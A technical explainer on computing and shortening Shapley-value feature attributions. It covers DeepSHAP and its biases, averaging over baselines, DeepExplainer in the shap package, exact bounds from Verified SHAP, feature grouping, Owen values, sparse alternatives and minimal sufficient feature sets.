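Lundberg and Lee had noticed the connection between DeepLIFT and Shapley values in 2016, when DeepLIFT had only the Linear and Rescale rules. In 2017, they suggested deriving the rule for each component of the network from Shapley values instead of choosing it by intuition. DeepSHAP solves the Shapley values of each component exactly, converts them to multipliers and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. For a feature $y_i$ that affects the output $f_3$ through two intermediate components $x_1$ and $x_2$, this gives

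$$\phi_i \approx \bigl(y_i - E[y_i]\bigr) \sum_{j=1}^{2} m_{y_i \to x_j}\, m_{x_j \to f_3}$$

The baseline is the average input, $E[y]$.

SHAP values can be computed exactly and quickly for three kinds of component: weighted sums, activation functions with one input, and max pooling. For the first two, the results match the Linear and Rescale rules. Max pooling, a layer common in image networks that passes on only the largest of a few neighbouring values, was the new case. Shrikumar and colleagues had listed it as an open problem because the only available method was to use the gradient, which gives all the credit to the largest value.

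Lundberg and Lee illustrate the maximum with a story about three men who score 5, 4 and 0 on a quiz and together win \$5 because their best score is 5. The gradient would give all \$5 to the first man. The Shapley values divide the first \$4 equally between the first two men, because either could have won it alone, and give the last dollar to the first man, so the three receive \$3, \$2 and \$0. The paper's algorithm sorts the values first, so its running time grows with the square of the number of inputs rather than exponentially.

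DeepSHAP's explanation of a whole network can be inexact even when it solves each component exactly. In the ReLU example, it solves both the weighted sum and the ReLU exactly, but with a baseline of zero it still returns 2, 1 and −2. The ReLU has only one input, the sum, so that input's Shapley value is the full change in output. DeepSHAP then passes this credit back through the sum in proportion to the weighted changes, which ignores the interaction between the features.

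### Many baselines instead of one

The average input is a poor baseline for most networks. It can be an input that never occurs, such as a flat with 0.5 lifts. A network's output for the average input also generally differs from its average output. Suppose a network computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the background data consist of −2 and 2. The average input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but the average output is 1. For an input of 3, using the average input as the baseline gives $x$ an attribution of 3, while its SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction, or 2.

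Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) corrected this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. Their version explains the prediction once for each baseline in the background data and averages the attributions. In the example, the baseline of −2 gives 3 and the baseline of 2 gives 1, so the average is 2, the correct value.

The proof starts from the marginal value function, which averages the model's output over the baselines:

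$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{b \in D} f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

Here $D$ is the set of baselines. Each term in the sum is the value function for one baseline. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of $v$, so we can move the average outside it:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{b \in D} \phi_i(x, b)$$

The Shapley value for the whole set is therefore the average of the Shapley values for the individual baselines. This is the additivity property applied to background data. For linear models, averaging gives the same result as using the average input as the baseline, which is why the 2017 shortcut works for them.

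DeepLIFT users had already averaged over several baselines. For DNA, the original paper suggests shuffling the letters of a sequence several times and using each shuffled version as a baseline. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) notes that averaging over baselines works with most attribution methods and makes any one baseline less likely to dominate the result. The 2019 proof gave another reason to average, which is that the result can be expected to approximate SHAP values. The proof applies to marginal filling-in. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), who surveyed 24 methods in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, knew of no method designed for neural networks that estimates conditional values.

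### Chains of different models

The 2019 paper also extended DeepSHAP to chains of different models, such as a neural network whose outputs feed into a set of decision trees. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) developed this further in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. Their approach can explain each model in the chain with whichever method suits it, as long as the attributions for that model add up to the right total. For tree models, this can be TreeSHAP, a fast exact method.

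One possible use is in lending, where a bank's model may use a credit score from another company's model. Suppose the bank's explanation attributes +6 to the credit score, which is 20 points above the baseline. The credit company's explanation attributes 15 of those points to the applicant's lack of missed payments and 5 to the age of the accounts. Each point contributes $6/20 = 0.3$ in the bank's explanation, so the lack of missed payments gets 4.5 and the age of the accounts gets 1.5. The companies have to agree on a set of baselines, but neither has to show the other its model, whereas Kernel SHAP would need to run both models in sequence.

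This version adds another way for a feature to get an attribution of zero. If the credit score equals the baseline's score, the calculation would divide by zero, so the paper sets the result to zero. Every feature behind the score then gets zero for that baseline, even if the applicant's long credit history and missed payments both affect the score but cancel out.

### Why the result is still biased

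Averaging over baselines corrects the value function but not the errors in each backward pass, so the average includes any error DeepSHAP makes for a particular baseline. Adding more baselines gives a better estimate of that average, but the average can still be wrong.

Chen and colleagues (2021) describe Rescale and RevealCancel as the simplest cases of a larger family of rules. Each rule divides a neuron's inputs into $K$ groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group and shares it among the group's inputs in proportion to their weighted changes. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. Three groups would give the exact Shapley values for $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups, and a neuron can have hundreds of inputs.

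How the inputs are grouped also matters. In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared several rules on $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100)$ with 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. A new variant of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel.

DeepSHAP's attributions also depend on the network's structure. For example, suppose $x_2$ is never negative. The networks $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2)$ then always give the same output. But for an input of $(3, 1)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the Rescale rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network, and 2 and −1 for the second. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because they depend only on the outputs.

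If we subtract the second network from the first, the combined network always outputs zero. Neither feature has any effect, so both have a Shapley value of zero, but the Rescale rule gives them −0.5 and 0.5. So DeepSHAP doesn't guarantee the null-feature property, which is the one property of exact Shapley values that can shorten an explanation. DeepSHAP does give zero to a feature whose weights into the network are all zero.

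The 2021 paper acknowledges that DeepSHAP may break properties such as this independence from how the network is built. It recommends DeepSHAP for debugging a model or finding patterns to study further. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests running a method with full guarantees to completion or using a model simple enough to understand directly.

The survey by Chen and colleagues describes two less biased alternatives, DASP and ShapNets. DASP estimates how the network responds to random coalitions of each size by passing averages and variances through the layers. It was more accurate than DeepLIFT in tests, but the number of model runs can grow with the square of the number of features. ShapNets restrict each neuron to a few inputs, typically two to four. This makes each neuron's Shapley values quick to compute, but it limits what the network can learn.

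### Where DeepSHAP's zeros come from

DeepSHAP passes credit back to every input feature, without ranking them or penalising long explanations. Some features may still get zero credit, usually because they match the baseline.

As with exact Shapley values, using many baselines makes this kind of zero much rarer. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$ with an input of $(0, 3)$:

| Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
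| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | −2 | 3 |
| Average of both | −1 | 3 |

With only the first baseline, $x_1$ gets zero and the explanation has one feature. Adding the second baseline gives $x_1$ an attribution of −1. Both values are exact Shapley values because the model is linear. The attribution changes because the input is now compared with a set in which $x_1$ is 1 on average. The 2019 correction therefore tends to make DeepSHAP explanations longer, even as it brings them closer to SHAP values.

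Carefully chosen baselines can keep a feature's attribution at zero, as in the earlier example of a loan applicant and a baseline of the same age. Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When they compared him with 1,000 people from the general population, his age and sex were important. When they compared him with 1,000 men over 60 instead, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

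The Rescale rule can also give a feature zero when its exact Shapley value isn't zero. If we change $x_3$ to 4 in the ReLU example, the sum falls to −1 and the output is 0, the same as at the baseline. The multiplier is then zero, so all three features get zero. Their exact Shapley values are 1, 0.5 and −1.5, because each feature affects the output but their effects cancel out. This is less likely in a large network, where a feature usually reaches the output through many neurons and some of them will probably pass on credit.

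### Tests on images and on 60 features

Several experiments support DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, though few of them compare DeepSHAP's attributions with exact Shapley values.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT by erasing pixels to turn one handwritten digit into another. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with 784 pixels each, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. To turn an 8 into a 3, they scored each pixel by how much more it supported "8" than "3". They then erased up to 157 pixels with the highest positive scores and measured how far the network's prediction moved towards "3". On 1,000 images, erasing the pixels chosen by DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the prediction further than erasing those chosen by the gradient-based methods. DeepLIFT did worse with Rescale than with RevealCancel.

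Lundberg and Lee repeated the test on 20 images, changing 8s into 3s. They compared the original DeepLIFT, the newer version, LIME and SHAP values, and concluded that better estimates of SHAP values led to better choices of pixels. But they computed the SHAP values with Kernel SHAP, using 50,000 samples, so the test didn't directly evaluate DeepSHAP. The methods also had slightly different targets, since Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output, while the DeepLIFT versions explained the layer before it.

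The DeepLIFT paper recommends computing contributions to the layer just before the final probabilities, because the probabilities can hide how strong the evidence is. Suppose a network adds two features and converts the sum to a probability, which is 0.5 at the baseline. If the features are 50 and 0, the probability is almost 1 and the first feature gets a contribution of 0.5. If both features are 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each gets only 0.25. The first feature's contribution has halved even though its value has doubled. Its contribution to the sum would instead rise from 50 to 100.

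In another experiment, in 2019, Chen and colleagues compared using one baseline with using 1,000. They trained a network to 75.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and explained its predictions for photographs of dark objects. With an all-black image as the only baseline, the dark parts of the objects got almost no attribution, which is unavoidable because a black pixel is identical to the baseline. With 1,000 random training images as baselines, the dark parts got substantial attributions.

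The zeros in this experiment were misleading, since a horse's black coat is presumably part of what makes it look like a horse. The 2021 paper shows the same problem in photographs of three dark objects, a plane, a horse and an ostrich, and also finds it with two other attribution methods. These examples don't show how often the problem affects ordinary images.

The 2019 paper's test against Kernel SHAP used simulated data with 60 features. The features came in 20 groups of three, with a correlation of 0.99 or more within each group, and only one feature in each group affected the outcome. In the model, a neural network extracted features for a set of decision trees. The experimenters replaced all the features with their averages, then restored them one at a time, from largest to smallest absolute attribution. If a method ranks the features well, the model's accuracy should recover quickly.

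DeepSHAP did slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples and IME, another sampling method, with 4,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that sampling noise worsened the other two methods' results. All three curves rose steeply at first, so each method put useful features near the top. The test measures the ranking, which matters to someone who shows only the top few features, but a good ranking doesn't mean the attributions are accurate.

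In 2021, Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on other chains of models. On one that detected handwritten zeros, DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than the sampling methods, which used 100,000 samples each. The researchers also took the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and replaced them with average values. Replacing DeepSHAP's pixels changed the prediction more than replacing Kernel SHAP's or LIME's, and about as much as replacing IME's. For some images, Kernel SHAP's explanations looked different from DeepSHAP's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the package's default regularisation may be one reason. If so, the lasso step affected the comparison.

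The 2021 paper also cites evidence that DeepLIFT's explanations depend on the whole network. Leon Sixt and colleagues found that many methods for passing credit backwards give the same explanation regardless of the weights in the later layers, but DeepLIFT was the exception. DeepSHAP uses the same Rescale rule as DeepLIFT.

### DeepExplainer in the shap package

The shap package implements DeepSHAP as DeepExplainer, which works with TensorFlow and PyTorch models. It averages over user-supplied background inputs, and the documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 of them. DeepExplainer supports common layers, such as dense, convolutional and pooling layers, and applies the Rescale rule to activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid. It has no option for RevealCancel and doesn't handle the chains of different models from the 2021 paper, which has its own code.

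For max pooling, DeepExplainer's source code gives the credit to the positions of the largest values in the input and in the baseline, instead of using the exact Shapley values from the 2017 paper. With the quiz scores of 5, 4 and 0 and a baseline of zero, it would give all \$5 to the first man. This explanation is shorter than the one from exact Shapley values, but less accurate.

If a network contains a layer type that DeepExplainer doesn't recognise, the attributions may not add up to the right total. The package checks the total by default and reports an error if it is wrong. As with Kernel SHAP, individual attributions can be wrong even when the total is correct.

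DeepExplainer has no `l1_reg` setting. Its `ranked_outputs` setting selects which of the model's outputs to explain, such as the three most likely classes for an image, but each explanation still covers every pixel. A user who wants fewer numbers has to shorten the result separately, for example by grouping pixels into patches.

### Choosing between DeepSHAP and Kernel SHAP

| | Kernel SHAP | DeepSHAP |
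|---|---|---|
| Models | any | neural networks, and some chains that include other models |
| Access needed | inputs and outputs | the network's layers and weights |
| Cost with 20 features and 100 baselines | 208,800 model runs by default | about 100 forward and backward passes |
| Repeated runs with the same baselines | can differ | identical |
| Error | shrinks with more queries if the lasso is off | can remain with any number of baselines |
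| Non-zero attributions by default | at most 10 | usually most features |

The amount of computation DeepSHAP needs depends on the size of the network and the number of baselines. Adding features hardly changes it, except by making the first layer larger. This is a big advantage for images. With 784 pixels and 100 baselines, Kernel SHAP's default settings would take 361,600 model runs, while DeepSHAP would take about 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

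Repeated runs reveal Kernel SHAP's sampling error but not DeepSHAP's bias. A user can check for that bias by comparing a few DeepSHAP explanations with Kernel SHAP explanations computed with the same baselines, `l1_reg=0` and many more queries than the default. Setting `l1_reg=0` turns off the lasso, which would make the two explanations differ even if DeepSHAP were exact.

DeepSHAP's full list also helps someone who wants a short explanation, because it shows how much of the total a shorter version would leave out.

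### Exact values and bounds for neural networks

DeepSHAP's error is hard to measure because exact Shapley values take so much computation for neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes this possible for some networks with more than 20 features. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each Shapley value and narrows the gap between them until the user stops it or the bounds meet.

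The algorithm avoids checking every coalition by handling many of them together. For $x_1$ in $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$, with the same input of $(2, 1, 2)$ and baseline of zero, we first divide the coalitions into those without $x_3$ and those with it. Each group has half the total weight.

- Without $x_3$, the sum never falls below zero, so $x_1$ always adds 2.
- With $x_3$, $x_1$ adds between 0 and 1, depending on whether $x_2$ is known.

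The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore between $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 + \frac{1}{2} \times 0 = 1$ and $\frac{1}{2} \times 2 + \frac{1}{2} \times 1 = 1.5$. To narrow this down, we split the coalitions with $x_3$ according to whether they contain $x_2$. Those without $x_2$ have a weight of 1/6, and $x_1$ adds 0 to them. Those with $x_2$ have a weight of 1/3, and $x_1$ adds 1 to these. The value is $1 + 1/3 \approx 1.33$. We never had to split the coalitions without $x_3$.

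For larger networks, the algorithm gets its bounds using methods from neural network verification, which prove what a network can and can't output. The algorithm passes ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer and splits the groups whose bounds are still too wide. In the worst case, it has to split until each group contains a single coalition, so the running time can still grow exponentially.

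In practice, the algorithm often finishes much earlier. Boetius and colleagues divided an MNIST image into 64 patches, which gives more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. The algorithm found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across large groups of coalitions.

Verified SHAP's results on tabular data depended on the dataset as well as the number of features. The shap package's exact method ran out of memory above 20 features, while Verified SHAP computed exact values for a network with 22 features in 25 seconds and one with 25 features in 316 seconds. For a network with 60 features, it found every value to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but it couldn't reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. It failed to find useful bounds for three datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features. Most of these networks were small, with two layers of 64 neurons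 or fewer.

The exact values can also be used to check faster methods. In these tests, Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP on neural networks, as it had been on tree models. Kernel SHAP ran out of memory before it could match Verified SHAP's accuracy. A single Kernel SHAP run was much faster, but it doesn't show how far off the estimate might be. Repeating it 100 times to find out took 346 seconds on the 22-feature network, compared with 25 seconds for the exact answer. The same kind of check could measure DeepSHAP's bias on networks with more than 20 features.

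Bounds could also help decide which features to leave out of an explanation. Unlike sampling, Verified SHAP covers every coalition, so it can prove that a value is zero or too small to matter. But the bounds have to be narrow when many attributions are small. A margin of 10% of the network's output is enough to identify a dominant feature, but not to distinguish a feature that contributes 2% from one that contributes nothing.

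## Other ways to shorten a Shapley explanation

Kernel SHAP's lasso shortens an explanation by dropping features and refitting the rest. Other ways are to shorten the list of attributions after computing it, build a limit into their definition, treat several features as one, train a different model, or replace the attributions with a set of features.

### Showing only the largest values

The simplest approach is to compute every attribution, show the largest ones and add up the rest. The shap package does this in its waterfall plot, whose bars lead from the average output to the prediction. According to the SHAP documentation, the plot sorts features by the absolute value of their attributions and has at most ten rows unless the user changes `max_display`. The example in SHAP's *waterfall plot* explains a model that uses 12 features to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year.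 The first nine rows show the largest attributions, and the tenth shows the sum of the other three.

The displayed values are still Shapley values. If we show two features of $10a + 6bc$, the explanation is 10 for $a$, 3 for $b$ and 3 for "2 other features", whereas select-and-refit gives 11.5 and 4.5. If the Shapley values are −6, 5 and 4, we can show the −6 with a remainder of +9, but refitting that feature alone would change its value to +3.

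A large remainder is a sign that the list is too short. A small remainder is less informative, because many values of opposite sign may have cancelled. Two remainder bars, one for the positive values and one for the negative values, would show any cancellation.

The remainder can be accurate even if the small values in it are mostly noise. Kernel SHAP's estimates always have the right total, so the remainder's error equals the combined error of the listed values with the sign reversed.

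This approach makes the explanation quicker to read but not quicker to compute, since we still have to estimate every value. That hardly matters for DeepSHAP, which computes them all in one backward pass per baseline. With Kernel SHAP, the user has to set `l1_reg=0`. Otherwise, for a 50-feature model, the lasso keeps at most ten features and the waterfall plot shows nine of them. The last bar, labelled "41 other features", contains only the tenth value and 40 zeros. This makes all 41 features look unimportant, although the refit has moved the credit of 40 of them into the values that were kept.

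### Grouping features before computing

Sorting by size works badly when several features measure the same thing. Suppose ten indicators of a good neighbourhood each add €2,000 to a flat's price, and nine other features each add or subtract €5,000. A ten-row plot shows those nine features and puts the ten indicators in the remainder, although together they add €20,000.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) avoids this by grouping the features first and computing one Shapley value per group. The formula stays the same, with groups in place of features. All the features in a group become known together, so there are far fewer coalitions. Fifty features in five groups have 32 coalitions instead of about $10^{15}$, few enough to query them all, so neither sampling nor a lasso is necessary.

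Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning, such as everything about a flat's location, or by how strongly they depend on each other. The columns that encode a single category also form a natural group. Many models need the type of heating, for example, as one column per type, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. A reader wants one Shapley value for the heating, and treating the columns separately would also involve pricing flats with two types of heating or none. The pixels in a patch of an image or the points in a stretch of a time series can be grouped too. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) accepts a list of groups.

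Grouping features makes an explanation less detailed. Jullum and colleagues, for example, trained a random forest to predict car insurance claims from 23 features, which they divided into personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work, personal information raised the predicted probability the most. They think this is unsurprising given her commute and the two children who drive, but the explanation doesn't show whether those features were responsible, because the same group includes her income, education, job and other features. Effects can also cancel within a group. If the park and the cat ban in Molnar's example don't interact, a group containing both gets −€20,000, which hides the park's €30,000 contribution.

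Grouping also changes the question. Take a model that outputs 6 if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all present and 0 otherwise:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the features | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values of the groups $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$ | 3 for both together | | 3 |
| Owen values with the same groups | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

With $a$ and $b$ in one group, there are only two players, and neither contributes anything without the other, so each gets 3. Adding up the individual Shapley values would have given 4 for the group and 2 for $c$. Grouping $a$ and $b$ has raised the value of $c$ from 2 to 3, although neither $c$ nor the model has changed.

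*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing scores across different groupings. It also notes that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or simply because it contains several important features. Anyone who chooses the groups can influence the ranking. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may help.

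A group's value sometimes equals the sum of its members' values. Jullum and colleagues prove this for groups that are independent of each other, in a model that is a sum of separate functions, one per group. With marginal filling-in, or if all the features are independent of each other, the equality also holds when pairs of features interact, because an interaction is split in half whether it is between two features or two groups. In $10a + 6bc$, grouping $b$ with $c$ gives them 6, and grouping $a$ with $b$ gives them 13, the same as the sums. In simulations, Jullum and colleagues found that group values and sums diverged as features in different groups became more correlated. They also report a large gap for a non-linear model with independent features, but its interactions all involve pairs, so the exact values should agree and the gap probably comes from the simulation.

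Grouping correlated features also makes the choice between marginal and conditional filling-in matter less. In the town where flats have either both a lift and a balcony or neither, the two rules divided €15,000 differently between the features, but as a group the lift and balcony get €15,000 under both rules. In the other pricing model for that town, where the lift's SHAP value was zero for every flat, the pair gets +€5,000 for a flat with both. With the two features grouped, the calculation never uses the price of a flat that has only one of them.

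### Owen values and the partition method

Owen values divide the credit among groups first and then among the members of each group. Naudot and colleagues give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

$$\omega_i = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{g\}} \; \sum_{K \subseteq g \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|\mathcal{G}|-|T|-1)!}{|\mathcal{G}|!} \cdot \frac{|K|!\,(|g|-|K|-1)!}{|g|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_T \cup K)\bigr]$$

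Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group that contains feature $i$, and $Q_T$ contains all the features of the groups in $T$. The two fractions are Shapley weights, one between groups and one within $g$. The formula gives the average contribution of $i$ over only those orders in which each group's members join consecutively. With the groups $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$, these orders are $abc$, $bac$, $cab$ and $cba$. Whichever feature comes last adds 6, so $c$ gets 3 and the others get 1.5 each.

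Owen values keep the efficiency and null-feature properties but can violate symmetry for features in different groups, as they do here. Every feature still gets a value, so the list is no shorter, but a reader can start with the group totals and then look at individual values only in the group that matters. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses Owen values this way. It treats past load as one group, on equal terms with the other inputs, and then splits that group's credit among the seven previous days.

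The shap package's partition method extends the idea to groups within groups. It starts with all the features, splits them into two clusters, splits each cluster again, and divides the credit at every split. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the computation needed for exact values grows with $M^2$ for a balanced hierarchy of $M$ features, compared with $2^M$ for ordinary Shapley values. For linear models, the partition method gives the same values as ordinary Shapley values, according to the SHAP documentation.

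If the partition method runs out of queries, it stops splitting clusters, and the features in each unsplit cluster share that cluster's credit. SHAP's *Partition explainer* recommends this for text and images, where a phrase or a patch is a sensible unit, but not for tables. In a table, a feature that the model ignores could get credit only because it is in the same cluster as an important one.

For images, *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the shap package's inflexible hierarchy with one it builds from the image, so that the regions can follow the shapes in the picture.

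### Limiting the number of features in the definition

*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) argues against both cutting down a full list of Shapley values and selecting features with a lasso. The full list takes a lot of computation when there are many features. A lasso needs tuning, shrinks the values it keeps, and often selects the wrong features when they are correlated. The paper instead proposes Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR), which limits the number of features directly in the regression that defines the attributions.

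SISR explains a whole model instead of a single prediction. Its value function $v(S)$ measures how well the model performs with only the features in $S$, for instance by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains.

SISR also addresses a second complaint, that the usual regression approximates $v(S)$ by a sum even when the values aren't additive. It looks for an increasing function $T$ that makes them additive. In the earlier quiz example, three men score 5, 4 and 0 and win their best score in dollars, so their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. Raising the winnings to the 20th power makes them nearly additive, because $(5^{20} + 4^{20})^{1/20}$ is about 5.003. The attributions can then be 5, 4 and 0, which closely reproduce what every coalition would win. But they add up to 9 while the prize is 5, so efficiency holds only after the transformation.

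With $v$ measured from the empty coalition and $\gamma_j$ for the transformed attribution of feature $j$, SISR solves

$$\min_{\gamma,\,T} \; \sum_{S} \pi(S) \Bigl[T(v(S)) - \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j\Bigr]^2$$

subject to three conditions: at most $s$ of the $\gamma_j$ are non-zero, their squares add up to 1, and $T$ is increasing. The weights $\pi(S)$ are the Shapley kernel. Without the condition on the squares, shrinking $T$ and all the attributions towards zero would make the error as small as we like.

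The algorithm alternates between the attributions and the function:

1. Hold $T$ fixed and move the attributions a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Keep the $s$ largest in absolute value, set the others to zero and rescale the result. Repeat until the attributions settle.
2. Hold the attributions fixed and refit $T$ by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. It goes through the coalitions in order of value and averages neighbours wherever the curve would otherwise go down.
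3. Return to step 1 until neither part changes.

The updates in step 1 provably never increase the error, but this doesn't guarantee that the final set of features is the best one of its size.

In simulations with 10 to 25 features, of which three mattered, SISR found all three in every run at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, it found 81% of the relevant features when there were 10 features in total and 62% when there were 25. SISR could select up to 1.5 times as many features as actually mattered, and these percentages don't count the irrelevant ones it included.

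She also applied SISR to prostate cancer data with eight predictors of tumour volume. Shapley values ranked seminal vesicle invasion third, with more than 10% of the total importance, while SISR gave it almost none. She considers the Shapley result wrong, partly because AIC and BIC both drop this predictor from a linear model. But AIC and BIC measure what the predictor adds to the others, whereas Shapley values also credit it for what it reveals when other predictors are missing, which at least partly explains why the results differ.

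Another test used a model of Boston house prices and two measures of its performance, the second an increasing function of the first. The Shapley values changed a lot between the two measures, with distance to employment centres rising from a minor feature to the leading one. SISR's attributions barely changed. This is nearly guaranteed, because the condition on $T$ depends only on how the coalitions rank, and both measures rank them identically.

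She argues that apparent interactions often come from the scale of the value function. Some don't, such as the one between $b$ and $c$ in $10a + 6bc$. Each of these features is worth 0 alone, so any $T$ that makes the values additive must give zero to each, and therefore to the pair. But the pair is worth 6, so no increasing function can make this model additive.

SISR doesn't avoid most of the computation either. Its limit on features speeds up the regression, but we still have to query the model for each coalition. The full algorithm needs the value of every coalition, which is over 33 million values for 25 features. For a credit model with 20 features, She's experiment used a sample of 1,000 coalitions.

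### Training a model with concentrated attributions

If the developers can still retrain the model, they can make its explanations shorter at the source. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, adds two penalties to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{entropy}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{stability}}, \qquad L_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

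The first term is the ordinary prediction error. In the entropy penalty, $p_{ij}$ is feature $j$'s share of the absolute SHAP values for example $i$. The entropy is zero if one feature has all the credit and $\log M$ if all $M$ features have equal shares. For the explanation $(10, 3, 3, 0)$, the entropy is 0.92. Raising $e$ to that power gives about 2.5, so the credit is as concentrated as if it were split equally among about 2.5 features.

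The stability penalty is meant to keep explanations consistent for similar inputs. But Saadallah defines it as the average difference in SHAP values over all pairs of examples, similar or not, so it also penalises a model when very different inputs have different explanations.

Saadallah tested the penalties on ten datasets with LightGBM, which builds a prediction from a sequence of decision trees:

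| Average over five datasets each | LightGBM | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Regression: typical error (RMSE) | 11.78 | 11.45 |
| Regression: $R^2$ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Regression: entropy | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Regression: share of the top features | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Classification: F1 score | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| Classification: AUC | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| Classification: entropy | 1.83 | 1.65 |
| Classification: share of the top features | 0.86 | 0.89 |

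F1 and AUC measure how well a classifier performs, with 1 as the best score. The penalties didn't reduce accuracy here, and the scores even improved slightly. But the tables don't include error ranges, and the average RMSE mixes datasets with different units, so the dataset with the largest numbers dominates it. The stability penalty didn't improve stability, which fell from 0.64 to 0.63 in regression and from 0.865 to 0.860 in classification.

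The explanations became only a little shorter. For classification, the entropy fell from the equivalent of about 6.2 equally important features to about 5.2, and for regression from 3.2 to 3.1. The method sets an attribution to exactly zero only if the trees stop using the feature, so a reader who wants three reasons still has to shorten the list. Training may also lower the penalty by making a feature's effects cancel, as the lift's did, while the model still depends on that feature.

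With marginal filling-in, using a model with few features is a more direct way to get Shapley values of exactly zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews methods that find the best model with at most a given number of features. For linear regression, solvers can handle hundreds to a few thousand candidate features, and a recent method that runs on graphics processors handles up to 100,000. The restriction may reduce accuracy only slightly, because many different models often predict about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

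### Sets of features that guarantee the prediction

The last alternative gives up scores. Instead of asking how much each feature contributed, we can ask which features are enough to produce the prediction. A set $S$ is sufficient for the prediction $f(x)$ if every input that agrees with $x$ on $S$ gets the same prediction:

$$x'_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } x'$$

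The set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks this guarantee. Researchers call such a set an abductive explanation.

A minimal sufficient set can leave out the features with the largest Shapley values. Suppose the bank from the earlier example, which approves anyone with a steady income or a guarantor, now also requires applicants to have no recent bankruptcy. The three features are independent. Half of applicants have an income, half have a guarantor, and 98% have no bankruptcy. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, the average approval rate is 0.735 and the prediction is 1, so the Shapley values divide 0.265:

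| Feature | Shapley value | In a minimal sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.123 | in one of the two |
| Guarantor | 0.123 | in one of the two |
| No bankruptcy | 0.018 | in both |

The income and the guarantor have the two largest Shapley values, but together they aren't enough for approval, because the bank rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy. The minimal sufficient sets are "no bankruptcy and an income" and "no bankruptcy and a guarantor". Having no bankruptcy is essential for approval, but its Shapley value is small because nearly every applicant meets that condition.

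A simple way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features and try to remove them one at a time. Here we can remove the guarantor, because the other two features still guarantee approval, but we then have to keep both of those. If we had tried to remove the income first, we would have found the other set. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) describes a program, VoTE-XAI, that uses this procedure for ensembles of decision trees.

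The procedure needs only one check per feature, but each check has to cover every possible value of the removed features. Programs do this with logic solvers or, in VoTE-XAI's case, by passing ranges of values through the trees. They need access to the model's internals, and a check can be slow on a large model. The resulting set can't lose another feature and stay sufficient, but a smaller sufficient set may exist. Finding the smallest requires a harder search, as Vidal and Ferry explain.

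The guarantee can also make the sets longer than a reader needs, because it covers inputs that never occur in practice, and a single such input can force another feature into the set. A sufficient set doesn't show which of its features mattered most or what counted against the prediction.

### Sufficient sets from attribution scores

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) uses a weaker definition of sufficiency that is much easier to check. A set of features is sufficient if the model predicts the same class when all the other features have their baseline values. In the bank example, if the baseline is an applicant with no income, guarantor or bankruptcy, a steady income is sufficient by itself because the baseline already has no bankruptcy.

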